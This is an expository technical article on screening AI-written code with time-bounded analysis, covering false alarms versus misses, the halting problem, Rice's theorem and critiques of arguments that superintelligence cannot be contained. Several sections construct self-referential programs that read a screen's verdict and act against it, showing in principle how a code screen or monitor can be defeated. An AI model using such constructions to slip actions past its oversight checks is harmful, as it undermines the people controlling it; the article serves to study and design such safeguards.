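# Screening AI-generated code with time-bounded program analysis: guarantees and false negatives

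## What a screen does and how it can be wrong

Time-bounded program analysis examines a program for a limited number of steps or seconds to find out what it would do if it ran. Software engineers have long used it to find faults in code that people wrote. A newer use is screening code that a language model wrote before that code runs. For example, a user asks a model to clear old files off a disk, the model writes a ten-line script, and the software around the model must allow or block the script within a few seconds.

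In many products a person still makes that decision, though not always with much care. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans send each action through an automatic classifier instead. That classifier is a trained model and does no program analysis in the strict sense. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that does. Software parses the script, compares it with a set of rules (typically 50 to 100) about network, file and system access, and then runs it under a time limit in a container, an isolated environment. This adds 0.3 to 0.8 seconds from a cold start. Research on such checks looks thin, since a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security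 Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), puts only one paper in its category for static analysis of agent-written code.

A *program* is the full text that would run, including any routines bundled with it. A *policy* specifies what the program must never do, such as delete a file outside one directory. A *budget* is the number of steps or amount of time within which the screen must give an answer. A *screen* is a procedure that takes a program, a policy and a budget, always stops, and either accepts the program or flags it. The surrounding software, not the screen, handles flagged programs. It might refuse to run them, ask a person, or send them back to the model.

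Program verification, the field that tries to prove programs correct, holds a yearly contest called SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest round. As in screening, each tool is given a program, a property to check and a time limit. The limit is 15 minutes of processor time per task, while a screen for a coding agent has perhaps a hundredth of that.

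The deletion policy is a *safety property*, which means that every violation can be observed at some finite point in a run. A script that deletes the wrong file, for example, does so at a particular instruction. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* defines memory safety in the same way, requiring that no finite execution contain an invalid memory access. The requirement that a program eventually finish is not a safety property, because only an infinite run violates it. However long the program has been running, it may still stop at the next step. "Finish within a million steps" is a safety property, because a violation can be observed at step 1,000,001.

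### A script that deletes temporary files

The policy in this example forbids deletion outside the directory /work. The script goes through a list of file names, each a full path with no links or shortcuts in it, and deletes those ending in .tmp. Version A handles at most 100 names:

```
names = read_list("names.txt")     # at most 100 names
for name in names:
    if name ends with ".tmp":
        delete(name)
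```

In version B a routine called next_name, itself part of the script, works out one name after another, and there is no known limit to how many:

```
while more_names():
    name = next_name()             # no known limit
    if name ends with ".tmp":
        delete(name)
```

Neither version checks that a name lies in /work, so whether the script is harmful depends on the names in names.txt. If that file is already on the disk, won't change, and can be read by the screen, version A has exactly one possible run. That run has at most 100 rounds, and the screen can go through all of it in well under a second. The script is harmful if /home/ana/notes.tmp is on the list and safe if every .tmp name lies in /work.

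Now suppose that someone will fill in the list later. The script must then keep the policy on every list of up to 100 names. Trying out lists can't confirm this in any reasonable time, because a single name of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values. One bad list is enough to disprove it, and here a bad list is easy to find. A claim about one run on a known input is therefore much weaker than a claim about all inputs, and a screen's acceptance means little until somebody states which claim it stands for.

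Simulation supports the weaker claim. It steps through the program in an imitation of the machine, which records a deletion without removing any real file, and it shows exactly what happens in one run until the budget runs out. Real execution in a sealed environment shows much the same. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs model-written Python this way, with a time limit. The assistant only compiles C++, and it only checks R with a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the text. It labels each result as executed, compiled or linted, because a user might otherwise assume that R code that never ran was as well tested as the Python. *MuninAI* cautions that even for Python, a clean run does not show that the result is correct.

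Static analysis means reasoning about code without running it, and it can establish claims about all inputs. If version B had one more condition, so that it deleted a name only if the name lay in /work, an analyser could show that every route to the delete instruction passes through that condition. No sequence of names, however long, could then lead to a violation, provided that the other routines delete nothing themselves. Without the condition, the analyser would have to determine what next_name can return, which may be easy or hopeless depending on how that routine is written.

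Run-time monitoring observes a program as it runs and intervenes before a forbidden operation. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), for example, a language model checks a coding agent's system calls (the requests that a program makes to the operating system) as they arrive. A monitor doesn't have to predict the whole run, but it intervenes only after the program has started. If it halts version A at the 41st name, any deletions among the first 40 have already happened, and leaving the job half-finished can also do damage. A screen must be completed before the first instruction runs, so it can use only simulation and static analysis.

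### Two errors with confusing names

A screen accepts or flags each program, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can flag a program that keeps the policy, which is a *false alarm*, or accept one that breaks it, which is a *miss*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the first announcement of that feature, acknowledges that its classifier may let some risky actions through and may occasionally block benign ones.

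| Program | Screen | Name of the outcome | For a certifier of safety | For a detector of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accepts | Correct acceptance | True positive | True negative |
| Safe | Flags | **False alarm** | **False negative** | **False positive** |
| Harmful | Accepts | **Miss** | **False positive** | **False negative** |
| Harmful | Flags | Correct flag | True negative | True positive |

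The last two columns show why "false negative" is easy to misread here. "Positive" means that a tool has found the property it checks for. A certifier checks for safety, so its false negative is a safe program that it doesn't certify, which takes up somebody's time. A detector checks for harm, so its false negative is a harmful program that gets through. The claim that a screen "has no false negatives" can therefore mean either that it certifies every safe program or that it catches every harmful one.

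In *Soundness and completeness*, an essay on the vocabulary of program analysis, Meyer traces the confusion to this reversal and advises dropping the terms. One of his examples is an analyser that looks for dead code, meaning code that can never run, and wrongly reports live code as dead. In a style checker this mistake only produces a spurious warning, but a compiler that removes dead code would delete something the program needs.

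The word "sound" is also used in opposite senses. Meyer calls an analysis sound if it rejects every violation and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. The coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University use the terms the other way round, so that a "complete" tool finds all violations and a "sound" one raises no false alarms. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, defines an analysis as sound if its claims are true, which explains the clash. Soundness rules out false alarms if the claim is that a program has a fault, and misses if the claim is that the program is free of such faults. A screen's acceptance is the second kind of claim, so a *sound screen* is one with no misses. The claim is always relative to a stated policy and a stated model of how programs run. The assumption above that paths contain no links is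 part of such a model, and if it is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

### When the budget runs out

The table shows two verdicts, accept and flag, but the analysis behind a screen has three possible outcomes. It may prove the program safe, find a violation, or reach the end of its budget without doing either, which leaves the program *unsettled*. Under SV-COMP's rules, a tool likewise answers TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN, and a time-out counts as UNKNOWN.

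UNKNOWN scores 0 in the contest, but it is often the sensible answer. Beyer and Strejček list the other scores: 2 points for a correct proof, 1 for a correctly found violation, −16 for a false alarm and −32 for a wrong proof. Even if the contest did not require checkable evidence, a tool that guessed TRUE whenever it ran out of time would gain points only if more than 16 in 17 of those programs were correct.

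A screen has no such way out, because the script either runs or it does not. Somebody has to choose whether the screen flags or accepts unsettled programs, and the choice determines which error it can make. Suppose the simulation of version B has gone through 10,000 names, all of them in /work, when the budget ends. If next_name never produces a name outside /work, a screen that flags unsettled programs, a rule called *flag by default*, has raised a false alarm. If name 10,001 is /home/ana/notes.tmp, a screen that accepts them has produced a miss. The evidence is the same in both cases. As long as the analysis is right whenever it claims a proof or a violation, flagging by default can cause only false alarms and accepting by default only misses.

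Many everyday tools accept code by default, although they are not described that way. They report whatever matches their rules and let the rest through, which can include most of the insecure programs. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), static analysers flagged about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark.

Lecture slides from the University of Maryland list three problems that a static analysis may have to accept to be useful: it may never finish, it may raise false alarms, or it may miss errors. A time budget forces the analysis to stop, which replaces the first problem with one of the other two.

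### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A larger budget or a better analysis will shrink the set of unsettled programs but cannot empty it, because of a theorem that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a program p eventually stops when it runs on an input x, and no procedure does this correctly for every p and x.

The proof is short. Suppose that there were such a procedure, H. Given any p and x, it always stops, and it returns "halts" or "runs forever", whichever is true. A programmer could then use H as a part of another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the opposite of what H predicts for p running on its own text:

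```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H(D, D) returns "halts" and halts if H(D, D) returns "runs forever", so H is wrong in both cases. H can return no other answer, so no such H exists. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation of 1951, extends the result from halting to behaviour in general. Take any question about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, such that the true answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure answers it correctly for all programs. "Does the text contain the word delete?" is a question about text, and a simple search settles it. "Does the script ever delete a file outside /work?" is a question about behaviour.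 (Rice's formal statement concerns the function that a program computes. File operations come under it once the record of operations counts as part of the output.)

Suppose next_name in version B first simulates some program p on some input x, without touching any file, and then returns /home/ana/notes.tmp. The script then breaks the policy if and only if p halts on x. A screen that judged every such script correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

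The theorems rule out a procedure that always answers and is always right. They allow one that errs on one side only, and at the extremes such a procedure is trivial to build. Meyer gives the example of a bank that rejects every card transaction and so lets no fraud through; a screen that flags every program likewise has no misses. The theorems also allow correct answers about particular programs, even on halting. A loop whose exit condition is always true ends, and Meyer notes that existing analysers soundly determine termination for very large classes of real programs, especially when programmers supply hints.

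A sound screen is therefore possible, but how many safe programs it can accept is an open question. It cannot accept them all, though showing why requires a separate proof. The number matters a great deal in practice. Meyer holds that a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, but he also thinks people will keep using an analyser only if it raises almost no false alarms. Similarly, when *AgentBouncer*'s developers replaced the judging model with a fixed rule of denial, the coding agent became largely unable to work.

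## What a fixed number of steps can settle

The simplest screen simulates the program and compares each operation with the policy. Its guarantee is easy to prove, but it flags safe programs that run too long. More sophisticated screens flag fewer of these programs, though every sound screen flags some.

### Simulating one run

A simulator runs a program p on an input x for at most T steps. In that time, p either violates the policy, finishes without violating it, or is still running at step T with no violation so far.

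Suppose the screen accepts p only if p finished without a violation. This screen has no misses on input x, because a deterministic program takes the same steps whenever it starts from the same input. The real run of an accepted program will therefore repeat the simulated run, which had no violation. A safe program never violates the policy, so the only safe programs the screen flags are those that need more than T steps on x, and it flags all of them.

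Suppose T is 1,000,000 and version B of the clean-up script spends 60 steps on each name. If next_name produces 10,000 names, all in /work, the script finishes after 600,000 steps and the screen accepts it. With 20,000 such names, the script needs 1,200,000 steps, so the screen flags it even though the extra work is also harmless.

"Input" must cover everything the program can read, including the clock, random numbers and network replies. If the script behaves differently after midnight and the simulation ends at 23:59, the proof does not apply to a real run after midnight.

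A simulator can also settle some programs that never finish. A program's complete state is the contents of its memory and its position in the code. If a deterministic program is in the same state at two different steps, it will repeat everything between them forever, so it is safe if it has followed the policy up to the repeat. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a study of gatekeepers for AI-written code, uses this rule among others to label test programs. In principle the rule settles every deterministic program on a real machine, because finite memory has only finitely many states, but the wait can be impractically long. A program with 64 bits of changeable memory, its position included, can pass through 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states before it repeats one, which takes about 585 years at a billion steps per second.

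If the screen accepts programs that are still running after T steps, a harmful program can pass by idling for T steps before its first deletion. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally that for any program that halts on some input within s steps, another program computes the same function but halts on no input within s steps. Two programs with the same behaviour can therefore get different verdicts from a test of s steps, because the test depends on speed as well as behaviour.

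### Stopping the real run at the same step

Simulation becomes exact if the software around the screen also stops the real run after T steps, because the simulator has then already covered every step the program can take on input x. The screen can accept every program that followed the policy for those steps, even if it hadn't finished, and flag only those that violated it. It then produces no false positives or false negatives on input x.

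This doesn't contradict the halting problem, because the question is now whether p violates the policy within T steps, not whether it ever does. Pérez-Acle points out that any policy that concerns only the first T steps is decidable, because a simulator can run them all.

This exactness requires running everything twice, once in the simulator and once for real. The step limit also cuts long jobs short. With 20,000 names, version B stops partway through name 16,667 and leaves the rest of the files where they were. That is a nuisance for a clean-up script, but it could be serious for a program that copies a database and then switches over to the copy. The policy can cover this too, for example by forbidding any run that ends with the database locked, because the simulator stops at the same step and can examine the state the real run would end in.

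The limit must count steps, because a limit in seconds allows more steps on a faster machine. It may be lower than T for a policy like the one about /work, since a run that doesn't delete the wrong file in T steps won't delete it in fewer. If the policy also concerns the run's final state, the limit must equal T.

### Every sound screen flags some safe program

Now remove the step limit from the real run and allow the screen any method at all. Let S be a sound screen, with its policy and budget built in. The following program, Q, carries a complete copy of S as one of its own routines:

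```
Q():
    me = the full text of Q
    if S(me) = "accept":
        delete("/home/ana/notes.tmp")
    else:
        stop
```

S always stops, so Q always finishes evaluating the condition. If S accepted Q, Q would delete a file outside /work, and S would have accepted a harmful program. S is sound, so it must flag Q. Q then takes the other branch and stops without deleting anything, so Q is a safe program that S flags.

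The proof does not depend on how S works. S may analyse the text, simulate the run, consult a language model with fixed settings, or combine all of these, as long as it gives the same answer when Q runs it. S is wrong about Q whether or not it is sound. Soundness only determines which error occurs. An unsound screen might accept Q, which would then be a miss.

Random choices inside S don't help if S must avoid misses whatever the coin flips. S always stops, so it can use only finitely many sequences of flips on a given program. Q can try them all and delete the file if any makes S accept. Pérez-Acle likewise finds that a gatekeeper gains no power from coin flips if it must never admit a forbidden program.

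Q runs only slightly longer than S takes to check it. It assembles its own text, runs S once, and then takes a step or two more. If S needs 1,000,000 steps to check Q and assembling the text takes 5,000, Q finishes shortly after step 1,005,000. So even a screen that is far better than plain simulation on everyday code flags some safe program that runs only slightly longer than the screen does.

The simulation screen, for example, starts to simulate Q, which starts its own copy of the screen, which starts to simulate Q again. Simulating T steps takes at least T steps, so the simulated Q is still running its copy of the screen when the budget runs out. The screen flags Q because it has not finished. When Q is actually run, its copy of the screen returns the same result, and Q stops.

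*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses the same construction for termination. Its program, which resembles D in the halting proof, loops forever only if a checker reports that it always terminates. A checker that makes no false reports can never report this, so the program does terminate. The paper also extends the argument to a wider class of properties, including some that matter for safety. It focuses mainly on what people can know. Anyone entitled to assume that the checker makes no false reports can prove in a few lines that the program terminates, although the checker cannot report it. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that S is sound knows that Q is safe and could reasonably overrule the flag.

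Pérez-Acle proves a variant for certifiers that, unlike a time-bounded screen, may search indefinitely for a proof of safety. His program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the certifier is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden operation. He built such a program for each of four simple certifiers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each program added fewer than 950 characters to the certifier's own text. No certifier approved its program, and no program performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

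### How a program can use its own text

The first line of Q looks suspicious. If Q simply quoted its own text, the quotation would have to contain the quotation, and so on without end. The way out is to store a template with a gap in it and fill the gap with the template itself. This Python program prints its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The variable s holds a template for the whole program. In the template, %r marks where a quoted copy of s will go, \n is a line break and %% stands for a single percent sign. The expression s % s inserts the copy, and the result is exactly the two lines above. To build Q, a programmer adds the rest of Q, including the text of S, to the template and has Q pass the result to S instead of printing it.

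In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this always works. His result, *Kleene's recursion theorem*, is that for any program F with two inputs, there is a program e such that running e on any input y gives the same result as running F on the text of e and y. Every general-purpose programming language allows such programs. A screen can't prevent them by forbidding programs to open their own source file, because Q gets its own text without opening a file.

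Flagging every program that contains a copy of S might be a sensible rule, but it doesn't avoid the theorem's result, because flagging Q is the false alarm that the theorem predicts. The rule would also flag safe programs that contain S for good reasons, such as the screen's own test suite.

### Adding the program to an allow-list

A reviewer who understands the proof can add Q to a list of approved programs. The new screen, S₁, accepts a program if its text is identical to Q's and otherwise does whatever S does. S₁ is still sound because Q contains a copy of S, not of S₁, and S flags Q, so Q stops without deleting anything.

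Applying the same construction to S₁ gives a new program, Q₁, which S₁ must flag. Q₁ differs from Q, because S₁ accepts Q. The reviewer can approve Q₁ too, which gives a screen S₂ and a program Q₂, and the process can be repeated forever. All of these programs are safe, but S flags every one of them, because each later screen accepts everything that S accepts. So S raises false alarms on infinitely many programs.

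Approving Q is safe only because Q contains its own copy of the screen. If Q instead sent its text to the screen installed on the machine, approving Q would change the answer it received, and Q would delete the file. An allow-list is safe only for programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on the list.

### Programs with too little time to run the screen

The theorem applies only if Q runs long enough to finish running S. If the real run has a limit of T steps and S takes more than T steps to judge Q, the limit stops Q before it can delete anything, whatever answer S would have given. Q is therefore safe, and S may accept it without becoming unsound. The theorem doesn't apply when the simulator has a matching step limit, because simulating T steps of Q takes at least T steps.

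Pérez-Acle tested this on eight budgets between 8 and 1,024 steps. He wrote eight gatekeepers and, for each gatekeeper and budget, generated a program that ran the gatekeeper on the program's own text and then did the opposite of the verdict. With a budget of T steps, the gatekeeper that simulated all T took T + 1 steps and was right every time. One that simulated only half the budget finished after T/2 + 1 steps, so the program generated against it could still perform the forbidden operation at step T/2 + 3. The other six gatekeepers were also wrong at every budget, including one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, one that judged programs by their length, and one that forbade everything.

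Limiting the language can have the same effect as limiting the time. If no program in the language can run S, nobody can write Q in it, and the proof doesn't apply. A trivial example in Pérez-Acle's paper is the class of programs with exactly two instructions, which load a number and return it. A screen can recognise all such programs from their text and accept them.

### No algorithm can list the false alarms

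Since S flags Q, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, an algorithm can easily print infinitely many of its false alarms. Printing all of them is impossible. Suppose that an algorithm L printed, one after another, exactly the safe programs that S flags. The list may be infinite, provided that L reaches each program on it sooner or later. The following procedure would then decide whether any program p is safe on a given input:

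1. Run S on p. If S accepts p, p is safe, because S is sound.
2. If S flags p, run L and simulate p side by side, one step of each in turn.
3. If L prints p, p is safe. If the simulation reaches a violation, p is harmful.

Step 3 always terminates. If p is safe, it is a safe program that S flags, so L eventually prints it. If p is harmful, the violation occurs at some finite step, because the policy is a safety property. The procedure would therefore classify every program correctly, which Rice's theorem rules out, so L does not exist.

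For a policy that must hold on every input, the simulation in step 2 has to work through all inputs, giving each more and more steps. It still finds any violation eventually, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Even an automatic process that kept adding programs to an allow-list forever would either leave out some safe programs or eventually approve a harmful one. An algorithm can list the harmful programs, however, by simulating the first program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing each program when it violates the policy.

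The programs that S wrongly flags need not refer to S at all. Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In terms of the clean-up script, it would look like this:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        delete("/home/ana/notes.tmp")
```

The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample is known, and searches have ruled out any below 4 × 10¹⁸. As expected, Pérez-Acle's simulation found no violation in a million steps. He also ran a similar program that looked for a square of one million or more, and the simulation found a violation at step 1,001. A sound screen can accept the Goldbach program only if its method amounts to proving the conjecture.

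All this depends on violations showing up at a finite step, which is not true of every policy. Pérez-Acle also considers a confidentiality policy that requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published a value and the other has not, the second may publish it later or never, and no finite observation can show which. He proves that no algorithm can list either all the programs that keep this policy or all those that break it.

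His experiments illustrate this with a test that compared what the two runs had published after the same number of steps. At 4,096 steps it wrongly flagged 5,434 programs from a large random sample. In every case the two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, and more steps would not have cleared them. Some other requirements are easier to check than safety properties, since a single observation can show that a program has met them for good. One example is "Write a signed statement before taking any other action", because nothing the program does after writing the statement can undo that.

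### The cost of an exact answer

Simulation takes time, even where it gives an exact answer. Theorists measure that time on *Turing machines*, abstract computers that read and write symbols on one or more tapes, one square at a time. Hartmanis and Stearns, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), proved a "square law" for simulating a machine with several tapes on a machine with one. Under this law, n steps may become about n², so a million steps could become a trillion.

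In *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966), Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about n log n with a second tape. Their simulator keeps all the simulated tapes side by side on one tape and brings the symbols it needs to a single "home" column. To avoid moving everything at each step, they divide the space on either side of that column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, and leave gaps. Most steps then shift only a few symbols near home. A rearrangement that reaches twice as far takes twice as long, but it is needed at most about half as often. Rearrangements of each size therefore take a constant multiple of n steps in total, and there are only about log₂ n sizes, which is about 20 for a million steps.

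On a computer that can access any memory location directly, the overhead of simulating a program can be a constant factor. A simulator might take 10 or 50 steps for each step of the program, however long the run is.

A screen can avoid this work for some programs by studying their text instead of going through their steps, but the *time hierarchy theorem* implies that it can't do so for all of them. Roughly, the theorem is that some problems a computer can solve in a given time can't be solved in substantially less. Hennie and Stearns prove their version with a machine that reads its input as the description of another machine, simulates that machine on the same input, and gives the opposite answer. A clock makes sure that it stops in time. Any machine fast enough for the simulation to finish gives a different answer from the simulator on at least one input, so no such machine solves the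 same problem.

Pérez-Acle adapts this proof to screening. Suppose a checker correctly decides, for every program and every T, whether the program violates the policy in its first T steps. For each T, there is a program that runs the checker on its own text and on T, then violates the policy only if the checker says it won't. If the checker answered well before step T, the program would have time to act on the answer and make it false. The checker must therefore take roughly T steps on this program, up to a constant factor on ordinary computers, so in the worst case it is no better than running the program in a sandbox for T steps. The result doesn't establish how fast a checker can be on typical programs, and it doesn't cover screens that may leave some programs undecided.

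The program that forces all this work is very short, since it has to contain only the digits of T. A T of one billion has 30 binary digits, and adding one more digit doubles T. *Bounded halting* is the problem of deciding whether a machine M stops on an input x within T steps. According to *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (2026), it is EXPTIME-complete if T is in binary. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input, and a problem is complete for this class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. No algorithm solves an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the input's length.

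A screen with a budget of a million steps can still simulate a program for a million steps, despite the EXPTIME-completeness result. That result applies when the step limit T is written in digits, and it rules out a general shortcut that runs in time polynomial in the length of the input. If the input instead gives T in unary, as a row of T marks, the same simulation takes polynomial time because the input is at least T symbols long. The amount of work is the same in both cases.

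### When the policy must hold on every input

Checking all inputs is harder, even for small T. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) considers whether there is any input on which a machine outputs 1 in fewer than T steps. This problem is NP-complete when T is written in unary. NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the input itself, which a computer can check by simulating the machine on it once.

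For a screen, a violation takes the place of the output 1, and one bad input is enough to show that a program is harmful. Whether a program is safe on all inputs is the opposite question, which makes it *coNP-complete*. Suppose a program reads values for the n yes/no variables of a logical formula, evaluates the formula and deletes notes.tmp if the result is true. The program is safe on all inputs exactly if no choice of values makes the formula true. Deciding that for formulas in general is a standard coNP-complete problem. Nobody has found a method that always solves it in polynomial time, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

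*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) distinguishes between asking about one fixed input and asking whether any suitable input exists. The difference remains when T is in binary:

| Question | T in unary | T in binary | No limit on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program violate the policy on this input? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Is there any input on which it does? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |

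NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the evidence may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

Trying every input gives exact answers, but only for very small programs. Suppose one simulated run takes a millisecond. A program with 20 yes/no inputs has 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and the screen needs about 17 minutes to try them all. With 40 inputs there are about 1.1 × 10¹² combinations, which take about 35 years. A thousand machines working in parallel would reduce that to 13 days, but ten more yes/no inputs would bring it back to 35 years. Even a name of five ordinary characters takes up 40 bits, so realistic programs need static analysis.

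### No formula gives a long enough budget

The *busy beaver function* shows that no computable rule for setting a program's step budget can catch every violation, however generous the rule is. This includes rules that give longer programs more steps, such as a million for a ten-line script and a billion for a hundred-line script.

Consider programs that take no input. There are only finitely many texts of n characters, so among the programs of that length that eventually halt, one runs for the largest number of steps. Call that number B(n). Short programs can run for a very long time:

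```
x = 9**9**9
while x > 0: x = x - 1
```

The two lines have fewer than 40 characters, yet they count down from a number with about 370 million digits. (An analyser can still tell at a glance that the loop ends, so a long run alone doesn't make a program hard to settle.)

No computable rule can give a step budget T(n) that is at least B(n) for every n, where B(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting program of n characters takes. If such a rule existed, we could decide whether a program of n characters halts by running it for T(n) steps. A program still running after that would have outlasted every halting program of its length, so it would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Every computable rule also falls short of B(n) for infinitely many n, because if it fell short for only finitely many, correcting those values by hand would give a computable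 rule that never fell short.

The same argument applies to policy violations. Let V(n) be the latest step at which any program of n characters first violates the policy. If some computable budget were at least V(n) for every n, a screen could simulate each program for that many steps and accept those that had not violated the policy, without making any errors.

The busy beaver function still appears if the rule may overlook some programs. In *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) use it to express how long one must wait until all but a given fraction of the halting programs up to a given size have halted. For any single n, a long enough budget exists, since V(n) is finite. But no algorithm can compute V(n) from n, or even find a number that is certain to be larger.

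## The view that undecidability defeats screening

Some authors conclude from results like these that nobody can rely on a program checker, however much time it has. The argument goes back to 1980s work on computer viruses and now appears mostly in writing about advanced AI. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

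### Cohen's contradictory virus

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly changed copy of itself. He proved that no procedure can distinguish viruses from all other programs. The proof, which also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), uses a program like Q in the previous section, with an infection in place of the deletion. This program infects other files only if the proposed procedure classifies it as harmless.

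Cohen argues that observing a program's behaviour doesn't avoid undecidability either. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, although this is a normal use of a compiler. Whether it infects anything depends on its input, so a monitor would have to detect the dangerous inputs, which is the same undecidable problem.

He concluded that for any particular virus there is a detector that catches it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that gets past it. In his example, a detector looks for 1234567 in a file's first line, and an attacker defeats it by writing 123456 instead. The second half of his conclusion holds for tools that accept whatever they don't recognise, but not for a sound screen, as long as the policy and the model of the machine are right. An author who knows such a screen can at most write a safe program that it flags.

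Cohen also argued that excessive caution makes a system useless, but he was discussing systems that track whose information has influenced which files. Exact tracking is NP-complete, so a practical system has to estimate, and a cautious estimate closes some files to people who could safely read them. Cohen expected such a system to become less and less usable until nobody shared anything, a state he called isolationism. This decline happens because files made from a restricted file inherit its restrictions. A screen judges each program separately, so one false alarm doesn't lead to another. It may raise too many false alarms from the start, but the method doesn't make their number grow.

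### The harming problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The 2021 journal version has the same theorem and proof. The proof starts from a hypothetical procedure, Harm(R, D), which always stops and correctly reports whether program R will harm humans when run on input D. A controller could then run R only if Harm returned FALSE.

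To show that Harm can't exist, the proof applies it to the following program, where p is any program and x any input:

```
HaltHarm(p, x):
    run p on x
    harm_humans()
```

The first instruction runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if p halts on x. This means Harm would solve the halting problem, as would an exact screen applied to the version of next_name that simulated p.

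To apply this result about all programs to a single machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Such a machine can run HaltHarm for every p and x, so no procedure can predict on all inputs whether it will harm humans. They reject restricting the machine to programs that are easier to verify, because they think formal verification suits tasks such as train scheduling, but not a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

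For many policies, the ability to run any program obstructs screening only if the forbidden operation can follow without a check in between. For example, if version B of the clean-up script checks that each name lies in /work, it stays safe even when next_name first simulates an arbitrary program. An analyser can establish this without determining whether the simulation ends. Harm to humans is harder to screen for because nobody knows how to write a condition that tests for it.

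### HaltHarm under a time limit

Suppose that a screen simulates HaltHarm for a million steps and also accepts any program that returns to an earlier state without a violation. There are four cases:

| What p does on x | Is HaltHarm harmful? | Result of the analysis | Flag by default | Accept by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts before the budget ends | Yes | Violation | Correct flag | Correct flag |
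| Halts later | Yes | Unsettled | Correct flag | Miss |
| Runs forever and repeats a state before the budget ends | No | Proof of safety | Correct acceptance | Correct acceptance |
| Runs forever with no such repeat | No | Unsettled | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

A screen that flags by default catches every harmful HaltHarm, however long p takes to halt. Its only mistakes are in the last row, where it flags harmless programs. The theorem therefore rules out an exact screen but not a sound one.

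Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires exactness. The control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise, so keeping every machine switched off would not count. They accept that in practice the best available result is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but they don't distinguish misses from false alarms. Their proof doesn't show how many false alarms a sound screen would raise.

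### Finite hardware

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about what a program does on one of them is decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that undecidability is still a barrier. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. For any machine M, a logician can write a statement that describes a complete run of M, ending in its halting state, on a grid of time steps and tape squares. Some finite grid fits the description if and only if M halts. A procedure that could check such statements against finite structures of every size would therefore solve the halting problem.

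A screen, however, protects a particular computer of fixed size. Gumbau Mezquita himself states that exhaustive search can decide safety for any fixed finite structure. He is concerned that an AI able to modify itself may reach a configuration that nobody has checked. The software around the screen can treat the modified program as new and have it screened before it runs. He discusses this option and notes that the system must then stop and wait after every change.

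Exhaustive search is far too slow for real computers, as the 585-year example in the previous section showed. Gumbau Mezquita supports this with a worst-case result that checking one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory limited by a fixed power of the input's length. He also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, every procedure takes exponential time for some specifications, but this doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial time. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete (accepting every safe system) and fast at once. A screen can still be sound and fast if it flags some safe programs.

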